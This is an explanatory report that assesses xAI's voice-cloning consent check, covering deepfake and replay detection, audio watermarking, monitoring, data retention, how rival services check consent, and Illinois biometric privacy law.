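Commercial detectors are more accurate than academic ones but still miss some fakes. In a test on clips from seven social media platforms, with fakes from unknown generators, the commercial detector ARCAS had an error rate of 11.05% and caught 79% of the fakes. The best academic system had an error rate of 27.65%. The platforms had compressed the clips, and many had music or other noise behind the voice, so they were harder to classify than a passphrase recorded in a quiet room.

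xAI would have one advantage. It can produce unlimited speech from its own model, so it could train a detector to recognise that model's output very well. King expects clones from known commercial services to be easy to detect for this reason. But an impostor can choose the generator, and King cites a study in which some detectors failed even on familiar ones after almost trivial changes.

#### Replayed speech

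Playing speech through a loudspeaker and re-recording it can hide the flaws that a detector looks for, because the loudspeaker, the room and the second microphone all change the sound. *EchoFake* (2025) presents a dataset for measuring this effect. It contains real and synthetic speech, both in the original and re-recorded in various rooms and at various distances.

Selvarajan and colleagues tested ARCAS on it. The last column is added here to show what a consent check would need.

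| Clip | Flagged as AI-generated | What a consent check should do |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 0.06% | Accept |
| Synthetic speech | 99.84% | Reject |
| Real speech, replayed | 0.63% | Reject |
| Synthetic speech, replayed | 57.62% | Reject |

ARCAS is supposed to separate human speech from synthetic speech, and a recording of a human is human speech, so the third row is not a failure by ARCAS. But xAI promises that nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording. To keep that promise, it would also need a detector for replayed recordings.

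The fourth row matters more, because the passphrase already keeps out most ordinary recordings. If speaker matching accepts 83% of cloned speech, the highest rate Hong and colleagues found, and the two systems make mistakes independently, about one clone in 750 gets through both when the detector catches 99.84% of clones. When it catches 57.62%, about one in three does. The figures come from different languages and recordings, so they only illustrate how much the result depends on replay.

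*ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports a separate task for replay attacks, which proved difficult to detect in real, varied rooms. ASVspoof 5, the 2024 challenge, had no such task, so its excellent scores don't measure how well systems detect replay.

Detectors improve when developers design them to handle replayed audio. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort clips into the four kinds in the table. One part detects whether the voice is human, and another detects whether the clip has been played through a loudspeaker. Replay particularly affects high frequencies, so they gave the second part extra measurements of the sound's spectrum. On the EchoFake test with unfamiliar speakers, generators and replay conditions, the network's equal error rate was 3.05%, compared with 11.86% for an earlier system. This test counted only live human speech as genuine, which is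 the distinction xAI needs.

Unfamiliar equipment still makes replayed speech harder to classify. He and colleagues also made about 185,000 replayed synthetic clips in Chinese, using nine loudspeakers and ten recording devices. Their system labelled 96.95% of the clips correctly when only the generator was unfamiliar, 83.00% when only the devices were, and 73.75% when both were. Some of the mistakes would be harmless in a consent check, since a clip mislabelled as replayed human speech would still fail. But xAI's customers record on whatever microphone they own, so unfamiliar devices would be normal.

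### What a detector would cost honest customers

King concludes that detection will never be perfect, and that every detector will flag some genuine speech. How often this happens depends on who is speaking and how they record. In one multilingual test, ARCAS flagged 22.3% of real Polish recordings as fake, but at most 4.4% in each of the other seven languages. Adding background noise raised the error rate of the detector Hong and colleagues used from 0.83% to 16.24%, though training on noisy speech brought it down to 2.55%.

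xAI could soften this by giving people whom the detector flags another way to prove who they are, perhaps a short video call with a member of staff. That would be expensive for a feature that costs nothing to use, but only a small share of customers should need it.

Another approach is to check for signs of a living speaker. King describes a 2015 detector that checked for the small pop made when breath hits a microphone. xAI advises customers to use a pop filter, which is designed to suppress that sound. But King also thinks detectors that rely on one narrow cue are easy to defeat, so xAI probably loses little by suppressing this one.

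xAI mentions neither replay detection nor synthetic speech detection in its launch post or its documentation. It may still use them. Companies often keep quiet about fraud controls, and a team that has built its own speech models could certainly build a detector. But the two stages it does describe can't support a promise as absolute as the one in the post.

### Uploads by Enterprise customers

xAI's statement in the launch post that "Every custom voice" goes through both stages is hard to square with the API, where Enterprise customers upload an audio file and have no field for a passphrase clip or proof of consent.

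It is also unclear when a speaker would read a phrase, because the documentation shows no step for it between uploading a sample and using the voice. xAI tells these customers to upload a sample and "immediately start using it", and its example program requests speech in the new voice as soon as the upload returns an identifier.

Any file uploaded to the API is also a pre-existing recording, even if a willing actor made it a minute earlier in the customer's studio. The promise about existing recordings therefore can't apply to API uploads in the same sense as it does to the console.

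None of this shows that Enterprise customers go unverified. xAI may collect proof of consent when it signs the contract, or have staff review each customer's plans before enabling uploads. It may run undocumented checks on the uploaded file, or have speakers read the passphrase in a separate process. The post may also describe only the console, where most customers make their voices, and xAI may have used "every" carelessly.

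A contract would offer some protection by itself, because xAI knows who has signed it and can sue them or cut them off. A clause promising that the customer has the speaker's permission is much like the ticked boxes that Consumer Reports criticised, but a scammer with a throwaway account loses nothing by ticking a box. The greater risk with a contract is that a legitimate company uploads an actor's old recordings when its agreement with the actor never mentioned cloning. A passphrase would prevent that, because the actor would have to be there to read it.

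xAI could settle the matter with a sentence in the documentation on how it verifies uploaded voices.

### What the check does stop

The check still makes misuse harder. A teenager trying to clone a teacher's voice from a video, or a man trying to clone his former partner's voice from voicemails, would probably fail at the console and might well give up. Many people who would misuse a cloning tool on impulse won't learn to use a second one first. Biometric Update, reporting on the Consumer Reports study, likewise argues that "imperfect safeguards are better than none".

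Someone who can already produce convincing speech in the victim's voice also has less to gain from xAI, because a clone made from that speech would probably be worse than the one they have. xAI's live agents might still attract them, but free models such as ZONOS3-Mini copy voices with no consent check, so a determined scammer has easier options. This limits both the harm that a weakness in xAI's check could do and the number of victims a perfect check could protect.

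Social Media Today took a similar view at the launch. It said Custom Voices added no major new safety risk, since AI tools will lead to more deepfakes anyway, and that the check might even help. But it also expected misuse, and wrote that it "remains to be seen" how the process works in practice.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the Custom Voices check, so there is no outside evidence of how often it stops an impostor or turns away a genuine speaker. Such a test need not be elaborate. The Consumer Reports study covered six products using one employee's voice. A test of xAI's check would need more voices and repeated attempts, because the system works by probabilities and a single result reveals little. It should also include Enterprise uploads, which an outside tester could reach only with a contract or xAI's cooperation.

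## What controls a cloned voice after it has been created?

xAI checks the speaker once, before it creates the voice. The voice then keeps working until someone deletes it, and xAI describes no expiry date and no later check. From then on, the speaker depends mostly on the team that holds the voice, and on xAI noticing any misuse.

Any program that has the voice's identifier and one of the team's API keys can make the voice say something new. The speaker doesn't have to approve the text, and xAI's documentation mentions no way for them to see it. Keys sometimes leak, for example when a programmer leaves one in published code. According to SpaceXSI's *Security* page, xAI works with the code-hosting site GitHub to find leaked keys, then disables them and emails the customer. A team's administrators can also disable keys and search a log of the team's activity.

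A program with a key can also download the original reference recording. This is useful for backups, but a thief might value the recording more than the cloned voice. It contains up to two minutes of clean speech, made for cloning, and a free model such as ZONOS3-Mini could clone the voice from it. Disabling the key afterwards wouldn't stop the thief from using a recording they had already downloaded.

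Deleting a voice removes it and its recording from xAI's service. It does not affect audio the team has already generated or copies of the recording that someone has downloaded.

### When the speaker leaves

Suppose Clara works for the online shop and records her voice for its phone agent. She reads the passphrase, passes both stages and is happy with the result. A year later she takes a job with a competitor, but the shop's customers still hear her voice.

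The voice belongs to the shop's team, so removing Clara from the team doesn't affect it. Her API keys also stay with the team, according to xAI's *Team Management* (2026), so the programs she set up keep running. If she kept a copy of a key, she could presumably still use or delete the voice until an administrator disabled the key. Without a key, she has no control over the voice.

Her previous manager at the shop may have known whose voice it was, but the information xAI returns for each voice has no field for the speaker's identity, the uses they agreed to or the date their permission ends. It consists of the identifier, a display name, a description, a few labels and the creation date.

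Clara could write to xAI. Under SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the part of the contract that covers personal data, xAI would pass her request to the shop. Unless the shop authorised a fuller answer, xAI would tell her only that it processes the data for a customer and that she should contact that customer.

The Enterprise terms, which cover all business customers of the API, not just those on an Enterprise plan, help Clara a little more. Under them, the shop promises that, to the best of its knowledge, it has and will maintain every consent it needs for what it submits. If Clara validly withdrew her consent, the shop would arguably break that promise by keeping the voice. But the terms give outsiders no rights, so only xAI could act on the breach. Whether she can withdraw at all depends on her agreement with the shop and on the law. Before she read the passphrase, she would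 have been wise to agree with the shop on how long it could use her voice.

xAI could give speakers more control fairly cheaply. It could ask for an email address during the passphrase check and later send the speaker a link for withdrawing consent. Businesses would dislike a brand voice that a former employee could switch off on a Friday afternoon, but a notice period of a month or two would deal with most of that.

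### What xAI forbids

xAI's rules for using the voice are in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August. Customers may not deceptively impersonate a real person, defraud or scam anyone, or portray a person in a false light. They also may not strip out watermarks or provenance metadata (information attached to a file about where it came from). These rules apply to built-in voices as well, so they cover the fake tax official whom a consent check would miss.

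The policy also prohibits "misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI". The Enterprise terms separately forbid customers to misrepresent xAI's output as human-generated. If a caller asks whether the shop's agent is a real person and the agent says yes, the shop has probably broken both rules. It is less clear whether the agent has to volunteer that it is an AI. An agent that speaks in its owner's voice and never mentions AI is hardly transparent, though the shop could argue that staying silent doesn't misrepresent the output as human-generated.

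xAI can suspend or close an account that breaks the policy, and its terms allow it to block particular text or audio without notice. It first has to learn of the violation, though. It accepts reports by email, but someone who has just lost money to a caller with their son's voice has no way of knowing that they should write to xAI.

### Does xAI mark its audio?

A watermark is a hidden signal in the audio that software can detect later. It could let people on a call, or at least an investigator with a recording of it, identify a cloned voice.

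The ban on removing watermarks doesn't show that xAI's speech contains one, because the policy covers all of xAI's products, including its image and video generators. Neither xAI's launch post nor SpaceXSI's *Text to Speech* guide mentions a watermark, though the guide describes the available audio formats in detail. xAI might still add one without disclosing it. That would help xAI's own investigators, but the public couldn't check for the watermark without a detector, and xAI doesn't appear to offer one for speech.

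xAI may now have to embed a hidden disclosure in the audio that cloned voices generate. California has required this of large AI providers since 2 August, along with a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The disclosure must identify the system, its version and the date. The rule applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users. Grok surely has that many, but the speech API might count as a separate system.

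OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance* on 31 July that supported audio from ChatGPT and its API now carries SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, and that its public verification tool accepts audio files.

### How a watermark works

A simple watermark adds a very quiet pattern to the speech. Let x_1 to x_n be the measurements that make up the audio, and let w_1 to w_n be a secret pattern in which every value is either +1 or −1, chosen at random. The provider sends out

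y_i = x_i + a × w_i

where a is small enough that listeners don't notice the change. To look for the mark, a detector that knows the pattern multiplies each measurement by the matching value and takes the average:

score = (y_1 × w_1 + y_2 × w_2 + … + y_n × w_n) ÷ n

Speech is unrelated to the secret pattern, so in an unmarked clip the products mostly cancel out and the score is close to zero. In a marked clip, the score is close to a, because w_i × w_i is always 1. The cancellation is never perfect, so the score varies randomly by about s ÷ √n, where s is the typical size of the speech measurements. A longer clip therefore makes the mark easier to detect.

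Suppose s is 0.1 and a is 0.001, a hundredth as large. Both values are invented, but the audio has 24,000 measurements per second, xAI's default:

| Clip | Typical chance variation | Score from the mark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.00065 | 0.00100 | 1.5 |
| 5 seconds | 0.00029 | 0.00100 | 3.5 |
| 20 seconds | 0.00014 | 0.00100 | 6.9 |
| 5 seconds, after a phone call | 0.00029 | 0.00033 | 1.2 |
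| 45 seconds, after a phone call | 0.00010 | 0.00033 | 3.5 |

A detector that reports a mark whenever the ratio is above 3 would wrongly flag about one in 740 unmarked clips. It would usually miss the mark in a one-second clip and almost never miss it in a 20-second one.

The phone call damages the mark so much because a traditional telephone line carries 8,000 measurements per second, which can represent only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. The original audio goes up to 12,000 hertz. If the mark is spread evenly over that range, the call removes two thirds of it, and the detector needs nine times as much speech to be equally sure. A provider could put the whole mark below 4,000 hertz, but would then have to hide it among the frequencies listeners need to understand speech.

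Compression causes a similar problem. MP3 encoders save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to hear, and a watermark has to consist of that kind of detail.

Re-recording also changes the timing. If the second device's clock runs 0.01% fast, the pattern is 12 measurements out of step after five seconds, and an error of even one measurement ruins the match in this simple scheme. The detector would have to try many alignments, or the provider would need a pattern that changes more slowly. Room echo adds delayed copies of all the sound, including the mark.

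Modern systems usually replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks, one that adds the mark and one that finds it. Developers train them together and damage the audio in between, so the first network learns to make marks that the second can still find. Google DeepMind describes SynthID as a combination of deep learning models for adding and identifying watermarks. Such marks should survive damage much better than the one in the table, but OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for programmers, says only that a SynthID watermark "may survive some transformations".

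Metadata is easier to lose, since converting or sharing a file can remove it, and an ordinary phone call has no file to attach it to. A fraudster could also use the marked speech as a reference recording for another cloning tool, whose output probably wouldn't carry the mark.

For these reasons, failing to find a watermark doesn't show that a person was speaking. OpenAI warns that its tool doesn't detect speech from other companies' models. A watermark would be most useful in a case like the Biden robocall, where investigators had time to trace the recording. It would do little to help a parent during a call, unless the phone company checked the audio as it arrived.

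### Monitoring the text

xAI has a more direct way to catch misuse of cloned and built-in voices alike, because it receives every sentence that a customer wants its text-to-speech service to read and could search for scam scripts.

xAI does check some text, but late. On its streaming connection, which returns audio in pieces, moderation runs after xAI has sent the audio. The guide also calls it "fail-open", which means that if the check breaks down, the speech goes out anyway. This avoids delays and keeps an outage in the moderation system from silencing every customer's agent. But it can't stop the first scam call, only help xAI to close the account before there are many more. An ordinary request for a finished file leaves more time for a check beforehand, though the guide doesn't mention one.

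Checking first would stop more fraud, but it would also block more legitimate speech. A real bank has to tell customers that it has blocked their card, and a crime novel may contain a ransom call. As with the speaker similarity check, false alarms could easily outnumber real catches, and the gap would be wider if scammers are rarer than impostors. If 100 of a million requests came from scammers, and a filter caught 90% of those but also flagged 1% of the rest, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. xAI could narrow the search by looking first at new accounts that generate the same plea for money hundreds of times in telephone-quality audio.

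Tracing the person who misused a voice can also be difficult. If an app lets thousands of people use xAI's voices through one API key, xAI sees only the app. For its text models, xAI accepts a "safety identifier", a code the app assigns to each user so xAI can tell them apart. xAI doesn't list its voice services among those that accept it.

By default, xAI stores the text of API requests and responses for 30 days in case it needs to investigate abuse. This creates a privacy risk because a support agent's conversations may include the addresses, debts and illnesses of callers who have never heard of xAI.

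Customers can avoid this with zero data retention, a setting that stops xAI from saving requests, responses and voice agent conversations. Under the Enterprise terms, xAI then keeps no copies even for safety purposes, and can't produce any if subpoenaed. Where the setting is available, a team administrator can turn it on in the console, so a fraudster could too. Taken literally, the terms also require xAI to delete the text once it has delivered the response, which leaves almost no time to check the text after the audio is generated.

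Other companies have had to make the same choice. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began keeping user data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for safety work, despite zero-retention agreements with several business customers.

### What xAI keeps

xAI has to keep the reference recording for longer than 30 days, since customers can download it for as long as the voice exists. The Enterprise terms set a general limit of 30 days but allow a different period where the documentation provides for one, which is probably how stored voices fit in.

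xAI requires customers to submit personal data only through the zero-retention version of its API, and calls any failure to do so a material breach. A recording of a named employee is almost certainly personal data, but keeping a custom voice requires xAI to store some data. Custom voices are also missing from xAI's list of features that stop working under zero retention. Either they are an unstated exception, or a customer who clones an employee's voice in the ordinary way is breaking the contract.

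xAI doesn't say in its documentation whether deleting a voice also deletes the passphrase clip and the speaker embeddings computed for the similarity check, and it hasn't said how long it keeps either. The embeddings may fall outside the general 30-day rule, which covers what customers submit and what the service produces in response, but not "system metadata and logs". An embedding that xAI computes for its own check could count as metadata.

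xAI promises on its *Security* page that it never trains on API inputs or outputs without the customer's explicit permission. This should cover reference recordings. But the shop is the customer, so it could agree to training on Clara's recording without asking xAI to contact her. By comparison, people who use the consumer version of Grok give xAI an irrevocable right to use any voice in their content, though they can opt out of model training when logged in.

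Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In December 2025, before Custom Voices existed, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero on whether it disclosed which data from its own products it used in training. In July 2026, xAI deleted customer data after its coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded far more than it needed. In one test described by Axios, the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes.

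## How do other voice cloning services check consent?

By late 2026, several of xAI's rivals had consent checks much like its own. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Speechify all ask for a recording of the speaker reading something aloud, and they compare that voice with the sample before creating a clone. When Consumer Reports tested six services in March 2025, four just took the customer's word that the speaker had consented. The current checks differ in what the speaker has to say, whether the phrase is new each time, and who can use the service.

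### Consent sentences at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI lets only approved customers clone a voice from a recording, and tells others to contact its sales team. The customer uploads two recordings through the API. In one, the speaker reads a sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent" and mentions OpenAI and a synthetic voice model. The other is the sample to be cloned, which can last up to 60 seconds. If the two voices don't match, OpenAI rejects the request.

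OpenAI publishes the consent sentence in 16 languages and warns that a recording will fail if it departs from the script. One consent recording can cover several voices by the same speaker, which is convenient because OpenAI advises customers to try different samples and keep the best result. Each organisation can have up to 20 voices made from recordings, compared with 30 custom voices per team at xAI. OpenAI states that customers can't create voices under zero data retention, while xAI doesn't make clear whether they can.

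Any OpenAI API customer can instead create a voice by describing it in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent. OpenAI requires no consent recording for this because no speaker is being copied. It forbids requests for a named person's voice, but a fraudster who only needs to sound like a tax official could use a voice made from a description.

Google added voice cloning to its Gemini API on 23 September 2026. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the customer supplies a 30-second sample and a spoken consent recording from the voice's owner, and Google checks that the same person speaks in both. *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground* (Willison, 2026) quotes Google's launch post, which invites customers to copy their own voice or one "you have the rights to use". A studio with a contract could therefore clone an actor's voice, but the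 actor would still have to record the consent.

The developer guide, Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, mentions the consent recording without giving its wording. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, the guide to a separate cloning product, gives an English consent sentence that is the same as OpenAI's except for the company name. The guide's Chinese edition, Google Cloud's *Chirp 3:即時 Custom Voice*, adds that customers can't substitute their own script and tells them to record the consent and the sample in the same environment. Using the same environment should reduce false rejections.

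In the Gemini API, Google stores up to 200 custom voices per project and deletes any that nobody has used for a year. Customers can also store the voice themselves as a key that expires after seven days. xAI describes no expiry. Google's one-year rule would eventually remove a forgotten voice, but it wouldn't help someone like Clara, whose former employer uses her clone every day.

Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* lists both new speech models as generally available. However, *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google blocks cloning in AI Studio, its website for developers, in the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois, among other places. xAI also excludes Illinois, but it offers Custom Voices in Texas.

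For Microsoft's personal voice service, the speaker gives their full name and states that they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used by" a named company to make a synthetic version. The customer must also enter both names in writing, and they must match what the speaker said. Microsoft also uses the statement to verify that the same person made the voice sample. Customers can record the statement in Microsoft's web portal or upload a file.

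Naming the customer makes the recording harder to reuse elsewhere. It also tells speakers whose product will use their voice, which neither OpenAI's sentence nor xAI's example phrase does. But a spoken name doesn't prove identity, since an impostor can say a false name as easily as type one.

### How Speechify tightened its check

Speechify changed its consent rules during 2026. Under the old rules in Speechify's *Create Voice*, an API customer sent a voice sample with the full name and email address of the person who had supposedly agreed, but the customer could make up the name and address.

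Speechify then introduced a phrase for the speaker to read aloud, but at first an account holder could read the phrase and submit somebody else's voice as the sample. In August the company began to reject such requests. Its announcement, *API*, warned programmers who had tested their software this way that the same test would now fail. xAI's speaker similarity check, which xAI announced from the start, is meant to catch the same mismatch between the two voices.

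On 13 September Speechify released a version of its API that accepted only the new method, and on 23 September it switched off the old name-and-email route for everyone. Speechify normally gives customers 12 months' notice of such changes. *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the company allowed less time because unverified cloning was "a safety liability, not just an old shape". Existing clones still work, however, so anyone who cloned a voice in July under a false name can still use it.

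A customer's program now requests a phrase from Speechify when the speaker is ready to record. The phrase works once, only for that customer, and expires after a short time. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the words and the speaker, and keeps the clip as evidence of consent. Cloning is available only on paid plans, according to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*.

Speechify also tells the customer why a recording failed, for example because the speaker misread the phrase or was the wrong person. This helps honest customers know whether another reading would help, but it also shows an impostor which part of the check to work on.

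One small drawback of the change is that Speechify no longer collects the speaker's email address. If the address was genuine, it would have let the company contact the speaker later about withdrawing consent.

### The complaint about Speechify

While Speechify was changing its API, law students at UCLA were testing its reading app and Speechify Studio, a website for making voice-overs. They then prepared the *Draft Complaint* (2026) for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. The complaint, dated 27 July, is addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

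Studio asked users to read a script aloud, but it accepted a recording with different words when the testers played one. Users could also avoid the script by uploading a file. They then only had to enter a name and tick a box to say that they had the right to use the voice. The complaint calls the script deceptive because users would assume that Speechify was checking it.

The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone read the message from the New Hampshire robocall. They also gave Speechify's voices several scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for $5,000 in bail, and Studio read them without a warning. The cheapest Studio plan with cloning cost $19 a month, and the testers could then use the cloned voice in the free version of the reading app.

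Speechify began matching speakers within five weeks of the complaint's date, but there is no good evidence that the complaint was the reason. Speechify's announcements don't mention it, and the phrase was already in use when the matching began. Senator Hassan had also asked the company about consent in April, which may have prompted the change. It is unclear whether the federation filed the complaint, which still has "Draft" in its heading.

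The testers' complaint is about the reading app and Studio, while Speechify announced changes to its API. The announcements don't show whether Studio now checks its script.

### ElevenLabs and its blocked voices

After the makers of the Biden robocall used its tools, ElevenLabs introduced a "no-go voices" policy to block clones of certain public figures. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes how the outlet got around the block and cloned Biden's voice. The same method worked for celebrities such as Taylor Swift. An account cost $1 a month at the introductory price, and about a minute of audio was enough.

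That finding is old, and ElevenLabs may have fixed the problem. In April 2026, its spokesperson still listed blocks on celebrity voices among the company's safeguards, but did not say how often they work.

Such a block is hard to build well. The obvious method is to compare each new sample with stored speaker embeddings of everyone on the list. Suppose the list has 500 names, and the software wrongly matches an honest customer to any one of them 0.1% of the time. If those errors are independent, the chance that a customer passes all 500 comparisons is

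0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the block would wrongly stop about 39% of customers. To bring this down to 1%, the company would need an error rate of about one in 50,000 for each name. With a threshold that strict, the software would probably miss some genuine recordings of the people on the list, such as a speech in a noisy hall.

A list also doesn't protect ordinary people, such as a schoolteacher or somebody's grandson, and ElevenLabs' protection for them is weaker. In the Consumer Reports test, it only required customers to declare that they had the right to clone the voice. ConductAtlas' *ElevenLabs Safety Policy*, an outside analysis of the company's terms, concludes that they leave customers responsible for getting consent. Customers who clone someone without permission can lose their accounts, and ElevenLabs may report them to the police. These penalties may deter a business, but not someone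 who opened an account under a false name.

### The services side by side

The ElevenLabs row dates from the Consumer Reports test, so its rules may have changed. The other rows show the position in late 2026.

| Service | Who may clone | What the speaker says | Does the phrase change? | Does it match speakers? | Can customers upload recordings? | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, console | Any customer | A passphrase | Not stated | Yes | No | US except Illinois |
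| xAI, API | Enterprise customers | Nothing in the upload request | Not applicable | Not stated for uploads | Yes | US except Illinois |
| OpenAI | Approved customers | A consent sentence | No | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini API | Gemini developers | A consent statement | Not stated | Yes | Yes | AI Studio blocks the UK, EEA, India, Texas, Illinois and others |
| Microsoft, personal voice | Not stated | A statement with the names of the speaker and the company | Only the names | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
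| Speechify, API | Customers on paid plans | A phrase from Speechify | Yes, every time | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| ElevenLabs (March 2025) | Paying customers | Nothing | Not applicable | No | Yes | Not stated |

xAI's console is the strictest of these about uploads. This makes it harder to use an old recording, but not impossible, because software can feed an audio file to a web browser as if it came from a microphone. Uploading is easier still, and it gives an impostor a choice. They can submit a synthetic clip directly, or play it through a loudspeaker first if that is more likely to get past a detector.

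xAI's API looks weaker than its competitors'. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Speechify all accept uploaded samples, but they ask for a recording of the speaker's consent as well. xAI's upload request has no place for one. xAI may verify these voices in some other way, but its rivals show that adding a consent recording to an API is practical.

None of the four rivals' guides mentions a test for liveness or synthetic speech. Someone who can already produce a convincing clone of the victim's voice could therefore have a good chance of passing any of these checks, unless the company runs a detector it doesn't describe.

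### A fixed phrase or a new one

A fixed consent sentence is simple to use because the company's lawyers can approve the wording once, translators can put it into 16 languages, and customers can have it ready before an actor arrives at the studio.

But a recording of a fixed sentence can be reused. Suppose an actor reads OpenAI's sentence for a game studio, and a freelancer there keeps the file. The freelancer could later submit it with a minute of audio from one of the actor's audiobooks. Both clips are real recordings of the same voice, so they should match. OpenAI rejects a consent record from another project, but the guide doesn't describe anything that would stop someone from uploading the same audio again as a new record. The freelancer would still need access to an approved account.

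Microsoft's statement would make this harder, because the actor would have named the game studio in it. Speechify's phrase would stop it, because the phrase would have expired.

A consent recording for one service could help someone fake consent for another. The actor has already spoken every word of Google's English consent sentence for Chirp 3 except "Google", and an editor could probably find or generate that word.

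Varying the phrase prevents this only if there are enough phrases. If a service picked at random from 100 sentences, an impostor with a clip of one sentence could keep requesting new ones until that sentence came up, which would take about 100 requests on average. Limiting requests or adding more phrases would help. Hugging Face avoids the problem in its demonstration by having a language model write new sentences for each speaker.

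Even a new phrase does little to stop someone with another cloning tool, which can say whatever the service picks, often within seconds.

### What the speaker agrees to

Speakers learn from OpenAI's sentence that a company is going to make a synthetic voice. This makes it harder to trick someone into recording the sentence, and it leaves better evidence if the speaker later denies having agreed. The phrase in xAI's launch post, "My voice is my key", doesn't mention a synthetic voice, so it has neither advantage. It is unclear from Speechify's guides whether its phrases mention cloning.

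Explicit wording also gives the software more speech to compare. OpenAI's English sentence has 21 words and takes about seven seconds to read, while xAI's example takes one or two seconds.

Reading a longer sentence is a nuisance, and strict matching will make some people read it twice. But the check happens only once per voice, and xAI already asks for a minute or more of speech afterwards.

Even the clearest of these statements, OpenAI's and Microsoft's, say that someone will make a synthetic voice, but not what it may be used to say, for how long, or how the speaker can withdraw consent. An actor who reads one to voice a game character hasn't specifically agreed to advertisements or political calls. Those terms have to be settled in a contract, and many people who record their voice for an employer won't have one that mentions cloning.

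Requiring spoken consent also excludes people who have already lost their speech. They might have hours of old recordings, but they can't read a new sentence aloud. xAI's console has this problem, as do OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Speechify. A company could make exceptions based on identity documents and a doctor's letter, though staff would have to review each case.

### Open access or approved customers

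OpenAI approves customers first and then checks each speaker. Approval lets OpenAI ask what a customer plans to do and gives it a known business to hold responsible. A customer who submits many mismatched voices also risks losing an account that took some effort to get.

The disadvantage is that many harmless users can't get access. A podcaster who wants to fix a misread line without recording again is unlikely to go through a sales team, and so is a person who has just learned that they are losing their voice. Both could use xAI's console immediately at no extra charge, if they live in a state where voice cloning is available.

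Requiring payment is a weaker safeguard. Speechify's paid plans keep out people who want a free clone, and a card payment may help investigators trace a user. But a plan costs little compared with what a successful scam brings in, and some fraudsters pay with stolen cards.

xAI has open access in its console and approved customers for its API. It seems to rely on the passphrase and speaker comparison for the first group, and perhaps on contracts for the second. OpenAI's example suggests that it doesn't have to choose. An approved company can still make an honest mistake about whether an actor agreed, and a consent recording would catch it.

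### Models that run without a check

All these rules depend on a company controlling customers' access to the model. With an open-weight model, there may be no such company, because the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. One example is ZONOS3-Mini, which fits on a phone.

A developer can include a consent check in the program that comes with the model. But the check is separate from the part that generates speech, so a user with some programming skill can delete it or write a new program without one. They can also skip the watermark if the program adds it after the model generates the speech. Developers can try to train a watermark into the model itself, which is harder to remove, though further training might weaken it.

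Developers could also withhold the software that turns a recording into a voice. If a model needs a speaker embedding, they could publish the model with ready-made embeddings and keep the embedding software on their own servers, behind a consent check. Users could then run the model at home but would have to go through the developer to add a new voice. Someone could still get around the check by training replacement software or searching for an embedding whose output resembles the target's voice. Withholding the software would also make the model less useful to researchers and to people who don't want to send their voice to a company.

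Such a change doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. The developer can't recall those copies, close a user's account or see what anyone generates.

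## Which laws apply, and why is Illinois excluded?

xAI offers Custom Voices only in the United States, and not in Illinois. Its documentation gives no reason for either limit. The likely reason for leaving out Illinois is the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), under which people can sue a company that collects their voiceprint without written notice and a written release. In law, a voiceprint is a measurement of a voice that can identify a person. The speaker embeddings that xAI computes for its similarity check may well qualify.

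### What BIPA requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) lists voiceprints as "biometric identifiers", along with fingerprints, eye scans, and scans of a hand or face. It exempts photographs, signatures and much medical data. It doesn't mention sound recordings, and it never defines "voiceprint", as Biometric Update's *Analyzing BIPA's newest class action trend targeting the use of voice-powered technologies* points out.

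The Act binds any company or private individual that obtains or holds such data, which would include xAI and perhaps a customer who controlled the voiceprint. It doesn't apply to government agencies, their contractors, or financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules, so a bank that recognises callers by voice faces less legal risk under BIPA than xAI does.

Before it obtains a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing that it is collecting one, why, and how long it will keep and use it. The person must then agree to a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data once the original purpose has ended, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. xAI hasn't said how long it keeps its embeddings.

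Since August 2024 an electronic signature has counted as a release, and the Act's definition of a signature includes an "electronic sound". A spoken sentence could serve as the release if the speaker had read the notices and meant the sentence as a signature. xAI's example phrase would be a poor choice because it mentions neither voiceprints nor consent. An employer may make the release a condition of employment, so someone like Clara, who recorded her voice for the shop's phone agent, would have little legal power to refuse.

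Even with a person's consent, the Act forbids a company to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" their biometric identifier. If a cloned voice contains a voiceprint, charging for speech in that voice might break this rule. Some courts have read the rule more narrowly, as a ban on giving others access to the data in return for something of value, but it is still awkward for a company that sells synthetic speech.

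### What a violation costs

People can sue without waiting for the state to act. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees.

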